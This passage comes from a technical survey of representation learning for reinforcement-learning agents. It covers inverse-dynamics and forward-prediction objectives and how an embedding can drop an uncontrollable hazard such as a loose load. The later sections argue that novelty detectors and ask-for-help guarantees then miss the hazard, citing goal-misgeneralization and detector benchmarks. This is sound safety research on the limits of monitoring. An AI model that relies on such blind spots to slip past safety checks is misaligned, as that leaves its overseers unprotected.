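With two distractors, the split clearly helped only on Reacher, where the model without it had collapsed. On the other tasks, the inverse loss was enough by itself. The split's advantage grew with the number of distractors. The split model succeeded on 57% of trials with 64 rectangles on Push-T and on 82% with 32 on TwoRoom, both roughly twice the unsplit model's rate. But its success rate on Push-T fell by about a third as the number of rectangles rose from two to 64, although they never covered the task.

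The split also helped a simulated robot arm that had to work out the position of its joints from the image. With 16 distractors, the split and unsplit models brought a cube within six centimetres of its goal about equally often (83% and 79%). The split model brought it within two centimetres more often (35% against 22%), though results varied considerably between training runs.

Without distractors, the split model did worse than SIGReg alone by 25 percentage points on Reacher and 18 on Push-T. Most of that drop seems to come from the inverse loss, since the unsplit model dropped nearly as much. The split itself may also hurt performance when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, because SIGReg requires both parts to carry some information, so useful details can end up in the part that the planner ignores. As evidence, the split model trained with rectangles scored 87% on Push-T when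 tested without them, compared with 78% for the one trained on clean images.

The method assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. CF-JEPA gives a person working next to the robot as an example of a setting that would need an extended model.

### Distractors that look like the agent

Sliding rectangles are easy to tell apart from a robot. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *AD3*, used a harder distractor, a recording of a second body like the agent's own, moving in the background. They trained models that divide the scene into a task-relevant part, driven by the agent's actions, and an irrelevant part. On two simulated walking and running tasks, they varied what drove the irrelevant part:

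- With no action at all, the model left both bodies in the task-relevant part.
- With the agent's own action, the two parts swapped roles, and the task-relevant part contained little about the real agent.
- With the actions that the recorded body had actually taken, the separation was nearly perfect.

A designer rarely knows a distractor's actions, so AD3 infers them. One network takes two successive states and the agent's action and produces a short code. A second network predicts the second state from the first state, the agent's action and the code. The code is too small to copy the whole second state, and the agent's action already accounts for the agent's own movement, so the code learns to describe the distractor's movement. These inferred actions separated the agent from the distractor about as well as the true actions did.

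CF-JEPA uses the first of these arrangements, because the forward model for its uncontrollable part receives no action. Its adversarial loss should keep the agent's body out of that part. But the objective doesn't directly keep a look-alike out of the controllable part, particularly if the look-alike moves smoothly enough to predict.

The inverse loss can also reward encoding a look-alike whose movements match the agent's. Suppose a second robot on a neighbouring track steps the same way as the agent's robot nine times out of ten. Its movement alone then gives 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify a left or right step. The agent's robot's own position gives the full bit, so a well-trained encoder does not need the neighbour. But if the agent's robot is as small in the image as Reacher's thin arm, the encoder may pick up the neighbour more easily.

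### Learning actions from unlabelled video

Everything so far assumes that someone recorded the agent's actions. Most video doesn't include them, so some robotics researchers train latent-action models, which have to learn a code for the action. An inverse-dynamics model turns two successive frames into a short code z, and a forward model reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and z. The training loss is the reconstruction error.

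Latent-action models reverse the treatment of distractors. A random screen doesn't help ordinary inverse dynamics predict the action. But a latent-action model has to reproduce the next picture, and its forward model can't predict a random screen without information from z. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* proves that, for linear models, if exogenous noise affects every direction of the observation, every code that minimises the loss contains some of that noise.

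The noise can even displace the action from z. Suppose z can hold one bit, the warehouse robot steps left or right at random, and a lit pixel registers as 3 instead of 1. Recording the direction of the step lowers the squared error by 1, while recording one pixel lowers it by 2.25. Training therefore favours using the bit for the pixel rather than the robot's movement.

The paper demonstrates the leak with real robot videos and copies in which a simulated robot of a different design makes the same movements. z is computed from the first frame of an original video and the second frame of its copy, and the model then uses it to continue from the original first frame. The predicted frame resembled the copy, so z had carried over the simulated robot's appearance. If z had described only the movement, the predicted frame would have shown the original robot.

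The paper finds that a small number of true action labels reduces the problem, as does training on pairs of recordings that show the same movement against different backgrounds. A third remedy, which needs no labels, is to predict optical flow, the apparent motion of each point in the image. This remedy is less reliable when the distractors move, because the flow includes their motion too.

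## When the discarded feature decides the right action

Most of the uncontrollable features in the experiments so far were distractors, so an embedding that left them out lost nothing useful. A traffic light is different, because a driver cannot change it but has to obey it. Rakelly and colleagues studied which training objectives are guaranteed to keep such features. They proved that action prediction has no such guarantee, and then showed it losing a feature of this kind in a simple video game.

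### What a policy needs from an embedding

Besides sufficiency for the best policy, which rules out aliasing states that call for different actions, Rakelly and colleagues use a stricter standard, based on a quantity called Q*(s, a). This is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. An embedding φ is Q*-sufficient if

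φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.

For the robot that loses a point at every step in cold weather, an embedding without the temperature is sufficient for the best policy, because the robot should do the same things in any weather. But the embedding is not Q*-sufficient, because the robot's expected reward is lower in the cold.

The stricter standard matters because a learning algorithm may never find the best policy, even when the embedding it uses allows that policy. Rakelly and colleagues cite a 2006 proof by Li and colleagues that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q* from experience, finds the best policy when the embedding is Q*-sufficient.

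They call a training objective sufficient only if every embedding that maximises it is sufficient. Action prediction could therefore fail this test even though some of its best-scoring embeddings, such as a copy of the whole image, keep everything. Failing the test means only that training may drop something the policy needs.

### The traffic light

Rakelly and colleagues show that action prediction fails by constructing a small decision process and an embedding that gives two of its states the same representation. The two states call for different actions, yet the embedding loses no information about which action the agent took. In a later article about the paper, Kate Rakelly presents this counterexample as a car approaching a traffic light.

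Suppose the car can stop or go. It earns a reward of 1 for going on green or stopping on red, and 0 otherwise. An embedding that records the car's position but not the colour of the light is still enough to infer every action, since a car that went is now past the light and a car that stopped is not. But the policy receives the same input under both colours. If red and green are equally common, any policy is right half the time, and the average reward is 0.5 instead of 1. Rakelly and colleagues computed the same drop in their example, from a return of 1.0 with the full state to 0.5 with the aliased state.

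Requiring the embedding to predict the reward as well is provably not enough if it only has to predict the reward of the current state. While the car waits at the line, it has earned no reward under either colour, so a single embedding for both colours predicts that reward perfectly. The rewards differ in the states that come next, so the encoder must distinguish those states. It could therefore record that the car has run a red light without recording that the light ahead is red.

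The forward objective, I(Z′; Z, A), does better. Rakelly and colleagues prove that it is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. The proof has two steps:

1. Later rewards depend on the present only through the next state. If the embedding and the action carry as much information about the next state as the full state and the action would, they also carry as much information about later rewards.
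2. The expected future reward of each action is then the same whether one computes it from the embedding or from the full state. Two states with the same embedding must therefore have the same Q* for every action.

In the traffic example, whether the car runs a red light depends on the action and the light's current colour, so an embedding that keeps the colour predicts the next state better.

To provide this guarantee, the embedding must also keep predictable details that the task does not need, such as objects away from the road and pavement. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no general method can keep less and still suffice for every task. They add that an encoder with limited capacity might use it up on a complicated moving background and lose what the task needs.

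The guarantee assumes that the data include every state, so it does not hold if the load never swings loose in the data. It can also fail when the reward depends directly on the action. Suppose a light changes colour at random at every step, and the agent earns a point for pressing the button of the matching colour. The current colour determines the best action but does not help predict the next state, so the forward objective does not train the encoder to keep it. Pendharkar's experiment, described below, tests nearly this case.

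### The falling fruit

Rakelly and colleagues tested their analysis on a video game called *catcher*, in which the agent slides a paddle left or right to catch a piece of fruit falling from the top of the screen. The agent gains reward for a catch and loses reward for a miss, and the game ends after one piece of fruit. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit.

They first recorded 50,000 steps of random play and trained a separate encoder with each objective. They added a bottleneck to the encoder trained on action prediction, making it as strong as they could without worsening the action predictions. They then froze the encoders and trained a new agent on each one, so that the agents could not recover anything the encoder had left out. They repeated each run five times.

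Agents with the action-prediction encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower scores than agents with the forward encoder. When a separate network predicted the fruit's position from the embedding, its errors were large with the action-prediction encoder and small with the forward encoder.

The gap grew when Rakelly and colleagues replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles that changed at every step. They suggest that when the objective does not require the encoder to represent the fruit, the encoder may represent some of the circles instead. In the ideal theory, by contrast, a strong enough bottleneck removes the circles too. An agent that learned directly from the images, with no separately trained encoder, also did badly, so the task needed a good embedding. The results were similar when the circles moved smoothly around the screen.

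In another test, they trained the agents to copy nearly exact values of Q* instead of learning from rewards. The average error was about the same with either encoder, but the policy using the action-prediction encoder played worse. They attribute this to small errors in a few states, which can change what the agent does there. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that an embedding has kept a feature that matters only at certain moments.

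Prediction-based objectives differ a good deal in which features they discard. In a version of the game where the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit, an encoder trained to relate successive states without the action that the forward objective includes failed to encode whether the gripper was open.

### A single bit that decides the reward

In *catcher*, the fruit is uncontrollable, relevant to the reward and fairly predictable. Pendharkar built smaller worlds in which these properties vary separately. Each world has one feature, a bit shown as a small patch in the image. The bit is either controllable or not, and either relevant to the reward or not, which gives four combinations. When the bit is relevant, the agent earns 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise.

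In the main tests, an uncontrollable bit keeps its value for another step with probability p = 0.5, so it is completely unpredictable. The rest of the image is a wave pattern that moves in a perfectly predictable way, so an encoder trained on prediction has something else to learn.

Pendharkar compared six objectives on identical encoders. One reconstructs the image, and the other five build on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains an encoder by predicting the next embedding instead of the next image. The five are plain JEPA, a version that receives the action, one with an extra action-prediction network to favour controllable features, an inverse-dynamics version, and one that also learns from rewards.

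After training, Pendharkar tested whether a linear classifier could read the bit from the frozen embedding. A score of 0.50 is chance, and Pendharkar counts the bit as kept at 0.75 or above. The table shows the average score over three runs in the main world, which has 12-by-12-pixel images.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
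|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with the action as input | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA favouring controllable features | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, random actions | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
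| JEPA with rewards | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the main result. With random actions, accuracy on the uncontrollable but relevant bit was close to chance for every objective that used neither rewards nor reconstruction. Learning from rewards preserved this bit perfectly and kept only the relevant bits. Reconstruction preserved it along with everything else.

By one measure, the embeddings that lost the bit in this world still used about 40 directions. They had therefore not collapsed, and had encoded the moving waves but left out the patch.

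Plain JEPA seems to lose the bit because the bit is unpredictable. In a second world, with larger images, the classifier read the bit from plain JEPA's embedding perfectly at p = 1, but only 61% of the time at p = 0.5. When Pendharkar increased the embedding's size from 16 numbers to 1,024, plain JEPA's score in the main world rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. The version with rewards scored 1.00 at every size up to 512 and 0.91 at 1,024, a dip that Pendharkar attributes to too little training. This test did not include inverse dynamics, so it doesn't directly show that a larger inverse-dynamics embedding would also lose the bit.

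Few reward labels were needed. With labels on 2% of the 20,000 recorded steps (about 400), the score reached 0.77. That just passes Pendharkar's threshold, but the classifier still got the bit wrong almost a quarter of the time. With labels on 5%, the score was 1.00.

This success is consistent with the proof that reward prediction fails at the traffic light, where the reward in the current state was the same under both colours. In Pendharkar's worlds, the reward arrives immediately and depends on the bit and the action together, so a network that predicts the reward from the embedding and the action needs the bit. In *catcher*, the reward comes only when the fruit lands, so predicting the next reward would require the fruit's position only just before it lands.

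The evidence for inverse dynamics under random actions is weaker than it may appear from the table. In the main world with an uncontrollable bit, nothing in the image responds to the agent, so no encoder can predict a random action better than chance. The inverse loss is therefore 1 bit whatever the encoder keeps, and it provides no training signal. *Catcher* is a more realistic test, because the paddle lets an encoder predict the action while ignoring the fruit. The evidence for the version of JEPA that favours controllable features is also weak, since its average of 0.67 on controllable bits came from one run that scored 1.00 and two that stayed near chance.

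In a third world, a grid with a marker for the agent, inverse dynamics under random actions averaged 0.60, with wide variation between runs. Pendharkar suggests that the random actions happened to carry some information about the bit in some runs. But over 20,000 recorded steps, random actions would typically match the bit between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and that deviation from chance seems too small to explain the result. Another possible explanation is that training does not completely erase what an encoder happens to preserve from the start.

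Pendharkar acknowledges the limits of the study, which has one author and uses only small synthetic images and three runs per result. It establishes that the loss can happen and why, but not how often it happens in natural data. It does not show that any large pretrained model fails at a real task.

### When the recorded actions depend on the feature

The same inverse-dynamics objective scored 0.52 on the uncontrollable, relevant bit with random actions and 1.00 with informative ones. Pendharkar recorded the informative actions from a policy that chose the best action but explored 20% of the time. If exploring means picking either action at random, the action matched the bit nine times out of ten. Keeping the bit then gives 0.53 bits of information about the action, which reduces the inverse loss from 1 bit to 0.47.

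Rakelly and colleagues also tried informative actions but got the opposite result. They recorded a new *catcher* dataset with an expert that moved the paddle based on the fruit's position. The encoder trained on action prediction still did not represent the fruit well, and the agent still played badly.

The retention condition explains the difference. An uncontrollable feature lowers the inverse loss only if it contains information about the action that the controllable features lack. The expert's movements depend on the fruit, but the paddle's change of position already shows which way the expert moved, so the fruit adds nothing. In Pendharkar's world, no controllable feature reveals the action, so the bit is the only clue. Recording a skilled policy therefore preserves the features it responded to only if the agent's visible movement leaves some doubt about which action it took.

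Longer gaps between observations can create such doubt, as they did for the operator who always stepped left on seeing a loose load. Efroni and colleagues sketch a similar counterexample, in which the exogenous part of the state stays fixed throughout a run and the policy depends on it. Their guarantee therefore requires a policy that ignores that part.

Leaving the reasons for an action out of an embedding is useful for some purposes. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) studies recordings of experts whose different goals are set by a hidden context. An encoder that learns by copying the experts can confuse the effects of that context with properties of the scene. The paper finds that inverse dynamics avoids this problem and also works better than forward prediction in the settings tested, even with no exogenous noise. But if an expert's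 hidden reason for stopping is a hazard, inverse dynamics removes the hazard from the embedding too.

When the careful operator in the warehouse backed the robot away from loose loads, the encoder did not need to keep information about the load, because the robot's positions already revealed each action. The same is true if a mentor stops the robot instead, as long as stopping is the only action that leaves the robot in place.

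Suppose the robot has two more actions, "ask", which sends a message to a supervisor, and "wait". Both leave the robot where it is and look the same on camera. The load is loose on one step in a hundred, and the mentor always asks on those steps. On the others, the mentor moves left, moves right or waits with equal probability.

The robot now stays in place on 34% of steps, waiting on 33% and asking on 1%. An embedding of position alone cannot distinguish waiting from asking, and leaves an average of 0.065 bits of uncertainty per step about the action. An embedding that includes the load leaves no uncertainty, so keeping the load lowers the inverse loss. The bottleneck in the *catcher* experiment would also have to keep the load, because removing it would make the action predictions worse.

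Ivashkov and colleagues list visually identical actions as a limitation of their method, but here this ambiguity makes the encoder keep the hazard. If asking for help turned on a lamp on the robot that the camera could see, the lamp would reveal the action, and the load would again be redundant for identifying it. The encoder could then record that the robot had asked for help without recording the reason. The ambiguity also wouldn't preserve the hazard if the load had stayed secure throughout the recordings, because the mentor would never have had a reason to ask.

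### Whether the loss is intended

Ivashkov and colleagues consider it "a feature rather than a bug" that action prediction can discard information a later task needs. An embedding that keeps everything is no simpler than the image, and a designer who wants an embedding of what the agent can control should not expect it to contain everything else.

The reply is convincing when the task concerns only what the agent controls. In *CF-JEPA*, for example, the planner only has to match the controllable part of a goal image's embedding, and the background doesn't affect which arrangement of the block or arm counts as success. An uncontrollable feature would matter to such a planner only if it changed the effects of the actions, and the method relies on the assumption that none does.

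An agent can also safely ignore an uncontrollable feature that affects the reward but never the best action. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang and colleagues give the example of a person who wants as much sunlight as possible in a room. The weather affects how much sunlight comes in, but opening the curtain is the best action in any weather. They show that ignoring an uncontrollable feature is safe if it does not affect the controllable part of the state and the reward is the sum of one term for the feature and another for the controllable part. Dietterich and colleagues had proved a similar result that allows the uncontrollable part to affect the controllable part.

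The traffic light does not meet this condition. If the reward were the sum of one term for the action and one for the colour, switching from stopping to going would change the reward by the same amount under either colour. In the example above, the switch adds 1 on green and subtracts 1 on red. Wang and colleagues themselves name traffic lights as something a driver cannot safely ignore.

The curtain does not strictly meet that condition either, if the sunlight entering the room is the brightness outside multiplied by how far the curtain is open. Ignoring the weather is still safe, because opening the curtain wider lets in more light whenever there is any outside. By the definitions of Rakelly and colleagues, an embedding without the weather is sufficient for the best policy but not Q*-sufficient. It would no longer be sufficient for the best policy if opening the curtain also let out heat,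 because on a dark winter day the heat loss might outweigh the light.

In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023), Liu, Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about cause and effect in the environment, that the smallest set of features sufficient for learning a policy contains everything that influences present or future reward, whether or not the agent controls it. They therefore reject the view that a policy needs only features that are both controllable and relevant to the reward. In their driving example, the set includes the surrounding vehicles and the weather as well as the car's own speed and position, but not the distant scenery or the music in the car, which the driver controls.

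Lamb and colleagues offer a partial defence of embeddings that ignore reward. They describe a robot arm that has to fetch a red block rather than a blue one. The blocks' positions and weights belong to the endogenous state, but their colours do not, so an embedding of that state is not enough to do the task. But if the arm had to keep trying until it brought the red block, colour would affect what happened to the arm next and would become endogenous. They expect success and failure to have such consequences in most natural environments. Where a run ends as soon as the agent receives a reward, as in *catcher*, they suggest adding reward prediction.

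This defence fits everyday mistakes better than disasters. A robot that fetches the wrong block can try again, and the recordings will show the consequence many times. A load that crushes the robot ends the run, and a careful designer will have made sure that the recordings contain few or no such cases.

A feature that action prediction dropped is lost for good only when the embedding is frozen and everything downstream depends on it. Rakelly and colleagues analysed objectives that train the encoder on their own, before any reward arrives. If reward also trains the encoder later, or if the policy receives the original image alongside the embedding, the agent can still learn about the dropped feature.

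The reply fails for some uses, such as deciding whether to ask for help, because the right choice depends on the hazard. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for passing safely under the load, loses 100 if the load crushes it, and loses half a point by asking for help. Passing under a loose load, with its 20% chance of a strike, is worth −19.2 points on average, so the robot should ask. Under a secure load it should go ahead. An embedding that represents both loads identically lacks the information needed for the best policy.

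The average score may hardly show the problem. If the load is loose on one crossing in a thousand, a robot that sees the load earns about 0.999 points per crossing. A robot with the aliased embedding does best by always going ahead, and earns about 0.980. At the traffic light, where both colours were common, the missing feature halved the reward. Here it lowers the reward by less than 2%, although the load will crush the robot about once every 5,000 crossings.

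## Why a new external hazard may not raise the novelty score

The robot whose embedding hides the load can still measure novelty, and a designer may count on that as a safety net. It has never seen a loose load, so the first one ought to look unfamiliar and make it ask for help. The argument that this can fail has three premises:

1. The encoder gives a scene with a loose load the same embedding as the same scene with a secure load.
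2. The novelty score depends on the current observation only through its embedding.
3. The robot asks for help only when the score exceeds the threshold.

If φ(o_loose) = φ(o_secure), then N(o_loose) = N(o_secure). Since the robot doesn't ask for help in the familiar, secure scene, it also doesn't ask in the dangerous, loose one.

No later calculation can undo the first premise. Let D be any rule that decides whether to ask from the current embedding, the stored embeddings and perhaps some random numbers. Its inputs are the same in both scenes, so

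P(D asks | o_loose) = P(D asks | o_secure).

D would give a loose load and a secure one the same score whether it compared angles, averaged over many neighbours or measured the disagreement among fifty networks trained on the embedding. Lowering the threshold would make the robot ask more often, but equally often under either load. A rule based on how unsure the policy is has the same limitation if the policy also works from the embedding. Including earlier embeddings doesn't help until the load has changed how the robot moves.

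*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that, for a choice between two actions, such a gap causes a loss exactly when some of the states that share an observation strictly favour one action and some strictly favour the other, with both groups having positive probability. In the example from the previous section, going ahead is worth 1 point under a secure load and −19.2 under a loose one, and asking is worth −0.5. If the load is loose with probability p, going ahead is worth 1 − 20.2p on average. A robot that can't tell the scenes apart should ask at every crossing if p is above 7.4%, and never ask otherwise.

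### The numbers for three embeddings

The earlier calculation compared each observation with 1,000 stored ones. Suppose instead that the robot has stored just one scene from its current position. Two random screens then differ in 10 of their 20 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and a loose load adds 1 to the squared distance. In the table, the threshold for the whole observation is a squared distance of 14, the lowest value that lets through at least 95% of normal scenes. For the other two embeddings, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the result shown.

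| What the embedding contains | Squared distance, secure load | Squared distance, loose load | False alarms | Loose loads detected per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, screen and load | 10 on average | 11 on average | 2% | 6% |
| Position only | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position and load | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The AUROC, a common measure of detectors, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here, a detector that uses the whole observation has an AUROC of 0.62, one that uses position alone has 0.5, and one that uses position and the load has 1.

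The whole observation does badly because ordinary distance treats every feature alike, and a different distance can correct this. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors of unfamiliar conditions, include one based on Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for more if the feature rarely varies:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of past observations, Σ describes how they vary, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 0.01, the screen contributes about 19 whatever it shows, because every pixel is always half a unit from its average. The load has never varied, so when it swings loose it adds 100. The raw observation contained the warning all along, whereas no distance can recover it from the position alone.

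### Whether the encoder really ignores a new object

Premise 1 is the least secure of the three. Training makes an encoder ignore variation that it has seen, such as the flicker of the screen, but it has never seen the load move. Consider an encoder that produces a single number,

z = w_x·x + Σᵢ wᵢ·pᵢ + w_h·h,

where the pᵢ are the pixels and each w is a weight that training can adjust. Suppose training sets w_x to 1 and all the pixel weights to 0. The weight w_h multiplies an input that was 0 at every training step, so it never affected the loss and training by gradient descent never changed it. It still has whatever random value it started with.

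If w_h starts at 0.3, a loose load at position 6 gives z = 6.3. The nearest stored embedding is 6, so the score is 0.3, compared with 0 for every familiar scene, and a threshold of 0.1 would catch the hazard. This would be luck, because if w_h had started at 1, the embedding would be 7, the same as for a secure load at position 7, and the score would be 0. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would remove the signal by bringing w_h to 0. Rounding the embedding to the nearest learned code, as Lamb and colleagues do, could also turn 6.3 back into 6.

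Deep networks can give quite unfamiliar inputs nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones, a failure called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network trained to separate two clusters of points on a plane. The network learned to compress the plane almost into a line, and a point far from both clusters ended up in the middle of one of the clusters.

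In deep kernel learning, a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, takes a learned embedding as input. The training objective includes the term log |K + σ²I|, where K is the matrix of similarities between training embeddings and σ² is the noise level. This term falls as the embeddings become more alike, so minimising it encourages them to collapse together. The inverse loss has no such term, but a forward loss or a bottleneck also rewards an encoder for discarding differences between inputs.

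Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two models of this type on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty could distinguish photographs of house numbers from familiar images. With an unconstrained encoder, one model classified familiar images with 93.6% accuracy, but its uncertainty detected the house numbers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), so high accuracy did not mean that its uncertainty was useful. With a constrained encoder, the same model's AUROC rose to 0.959, and the other model's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained encoders also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

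The constraint limits how far the encoder can shrink or stretch any difference between observations:

a‖o₁ − o₂‖ ≤ ‖φ(o₁) − φ(o₂)‖ ≤ b‖o₁ − o₂‖,

with a above zero. An earlier method, SNGP, enforces it approximately by capping how much each layer can stretch its input and by adding each layer's input to its output. van Amersfoort and colleagues use the same technique with a different output layer. They found that SNGP's own output layer can lose the warning even with a sensitive encoder. In a gap between regions of training data, it was properly uncertain after a thousand training points but confident after a million.

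The lower limit would keep a loose load visible in an inverse-dynamics embedding, but it would also bring back the television, which the embedding is meant to remove. The load would have to move the embedding by at least a, while a typical change of screen would have to move it by at least √10·a, or about 3.2a.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have trained an inverse-dynamics encoder on recordings without a hazard, then introduced one and measured the novelty score. The closest is by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024). *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going. A second agent, trained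 on the test levels, served as the mentor.

Some versions of the agent asked for help when their policy was unsure which action to take. This improved the average score, but they rarely asked when they met the coin in an unusual place. They mostly asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that maps familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. They tested one version on the raw image and another on the agent's internal features. The version with internal features did better, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. But its requests were unrelated to whether the coin was in view, and it did no better than asking at random moments.

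To find out why, they trained two further policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The one that received the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both policies scored far above every other method, so an agent can sometimes get help at the right time by using a clue that often appears alongside something it can't represent. But the policy learned that clue by training on the test levels, and nobody can provide such training for an unforeseen hazard.

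This is only indirect evidence about inverse dynamics, because the agent's features came from ordinary training on reward and a coin is not a hazard. It still illustrates the second half of the argument, since an agent whose features omitted the coin could not use them to ask about it.

Broader tests support the same conclusion. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, which introduced *YRC-Bench*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained policies in 19 environments to decide when an expert should take over. In 15 of them, policies that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The policies also trained under the test conditions, so the result shows that the features lacked useful information, but not that a detector could have used the raw observation without that training.

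Random asking also did surprisingly well in this benchmark. Premise 3 doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't depend on the score. If the robot asks on a random 5% of steps and the load swings loose ten steps before the robot would reach it, the robot has a 40% chance of asking at least once in time. The drawback is that it keeps asking, once every 20 steps on average, for as long as it works.

### Detectors that watch for changes in movement

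Most recent detectors for reinforcement learning target faults in the agent's own sensors, motors or movement. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine artificial faults, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and thrust whose effect slowly drifts. The best detector for sensor noise had an AUROC of 0.999. For a fault that altered the lander's movement only when it fired its main engine, the best detector reached 0.636. The faults could not include a new object, because the lander's observation consists of eight numbers that describe only its own position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contacts. A boulder rolling towards the lander would not appear in them.

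This work also casts doubt on some earlier evaluations. Many scores rise naturally during a run, so a detector can appear to detect a fault introduced halfway through when its score is only rising with time. When Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of fifteen detectors in six environments. The paper's own detector reached an average AUROC of 0.958. It compares how well a forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action with how well a second model reconstructs the current state from the next. The forward model alone did about as well and detected anomalies sooner, so the paper recommends using it alone.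 Such detectors suit faults that disturb the agent's movement. *DEEDEE* (2025) detects changed conditions with two simple features, where an earlier method used hundreds, and suggests that many anomalies affect an agent's trajectory in related ways.

A loose load has no effect on the robot's trajectory until it falls. If the embedding contains only the robot's position, a forward model predicts every step perfectly while the load swings overhead, and the inverse-dynamics model still recovers every action. Mittag and colleagues recognise a related problem: an agent may end up in unfamiliar territory where each single transition remains predictable. To address this, they tried a score for how unusual the current combination of state and action is. Adding this score to their main detector brought no discernible benefit, but the faults they tested all disturbed the observations, actions or movement,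 so the result is little evidence about a hazard that has not yet affected any of them. The added score would also miss the load if its only input were the robot's position.

### How early the warning comes

Prediction errors rise once a hazard interferes with movement. Whether they rise in time depends on how mild the hazard's first effects are.

Suppose water is leaking onto the warehouse floor. The robot's wheels slip with a probability of 1% on the first step, 2% on the second and so on, and a slip leaves the robot where it was. The first slip comes after about 12 steps on average. It probably does no damage, but it causes an obvious prediction error because the predicted movement didn't happen. The robot can then call for help before the floor gets much worse, even though its embedding contains nothing about water.

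The loose load gives no such warning, because it doesn't affect the robot's movement until it crushes the robot. A movement-based detector would register a large error only then, too late to prevent the accident. The CoinRun agent that asked for help at the far wall also asked too late, though it lost only a coin.

Smoothing the score can delay the alarm further. Mittag and colleagues average theirs over the last 20 steps, which reduces the effect of random spikes. At medium fault severity, this raised the AUROC by 0.040 compared with no smoothing. But a single step scoring 10 above normal raises the average by only 0.5, and a lasting fault takes 20 steps to have its full effect. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly wearing motor, but it would not be for a falling load or a pedestrian stepping off a kerb.

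### What the theory of asking for help assumes

Several papers prove that an agent can avoid disasters by asking a mentor, even when nobody has specified the dangers in advance. These guarantees are consistent with the missed-alarm argument because each assumes that the agent perceives the difference between the safe and the dangerous situation.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter construct an idealised agent that weighs many possible models of the world by how well they fit its experience. It keeps enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of its total belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to estimate the value of letting the mentor act. It defers if this estimate exceeds the worst-case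 value of its own policy by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. With high probability, the agent will not be the one to cause it for the first time. The proof uses an imaginary model μ_E, which matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Past experience can't count against μ_E, because E has never happened. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, so any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The probability of failure is at most

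(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the agent's initial belief in that model. If this belief is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999.

Let E be the event "the robot acts while the load is loose". If the robot's observations include the load, every action under a loose load has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot hands over to the mentor without needing to be told that loose loads are dangerous. But Cohen and Hutter define events in terms of the agent's own history of actions, observations and rewards, and E can't be defined from a history that contains only positions. The closest substitute is "the robot acts at position 6", which has happened thousands of times without harm, so experience has already ruled out the corresponding model.

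The guarantee is also limited to events that the agent's action brings about, so it would not help if a load fell without warning. Once the mentor has acted under a loose load, E has happened and the guarantee no longer covers it, although narrower events, such as stepping directly under a loose load, may still be unprecedented. In practice, the agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models.

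A second line of work replaces these models with distances, which makes the role of the embedding easier to see. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that wants to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They first prove that the task is hopeless in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. They then show that success is possible if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and satisfies a condition called local generalization:

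|m(x, π(x)) − m(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

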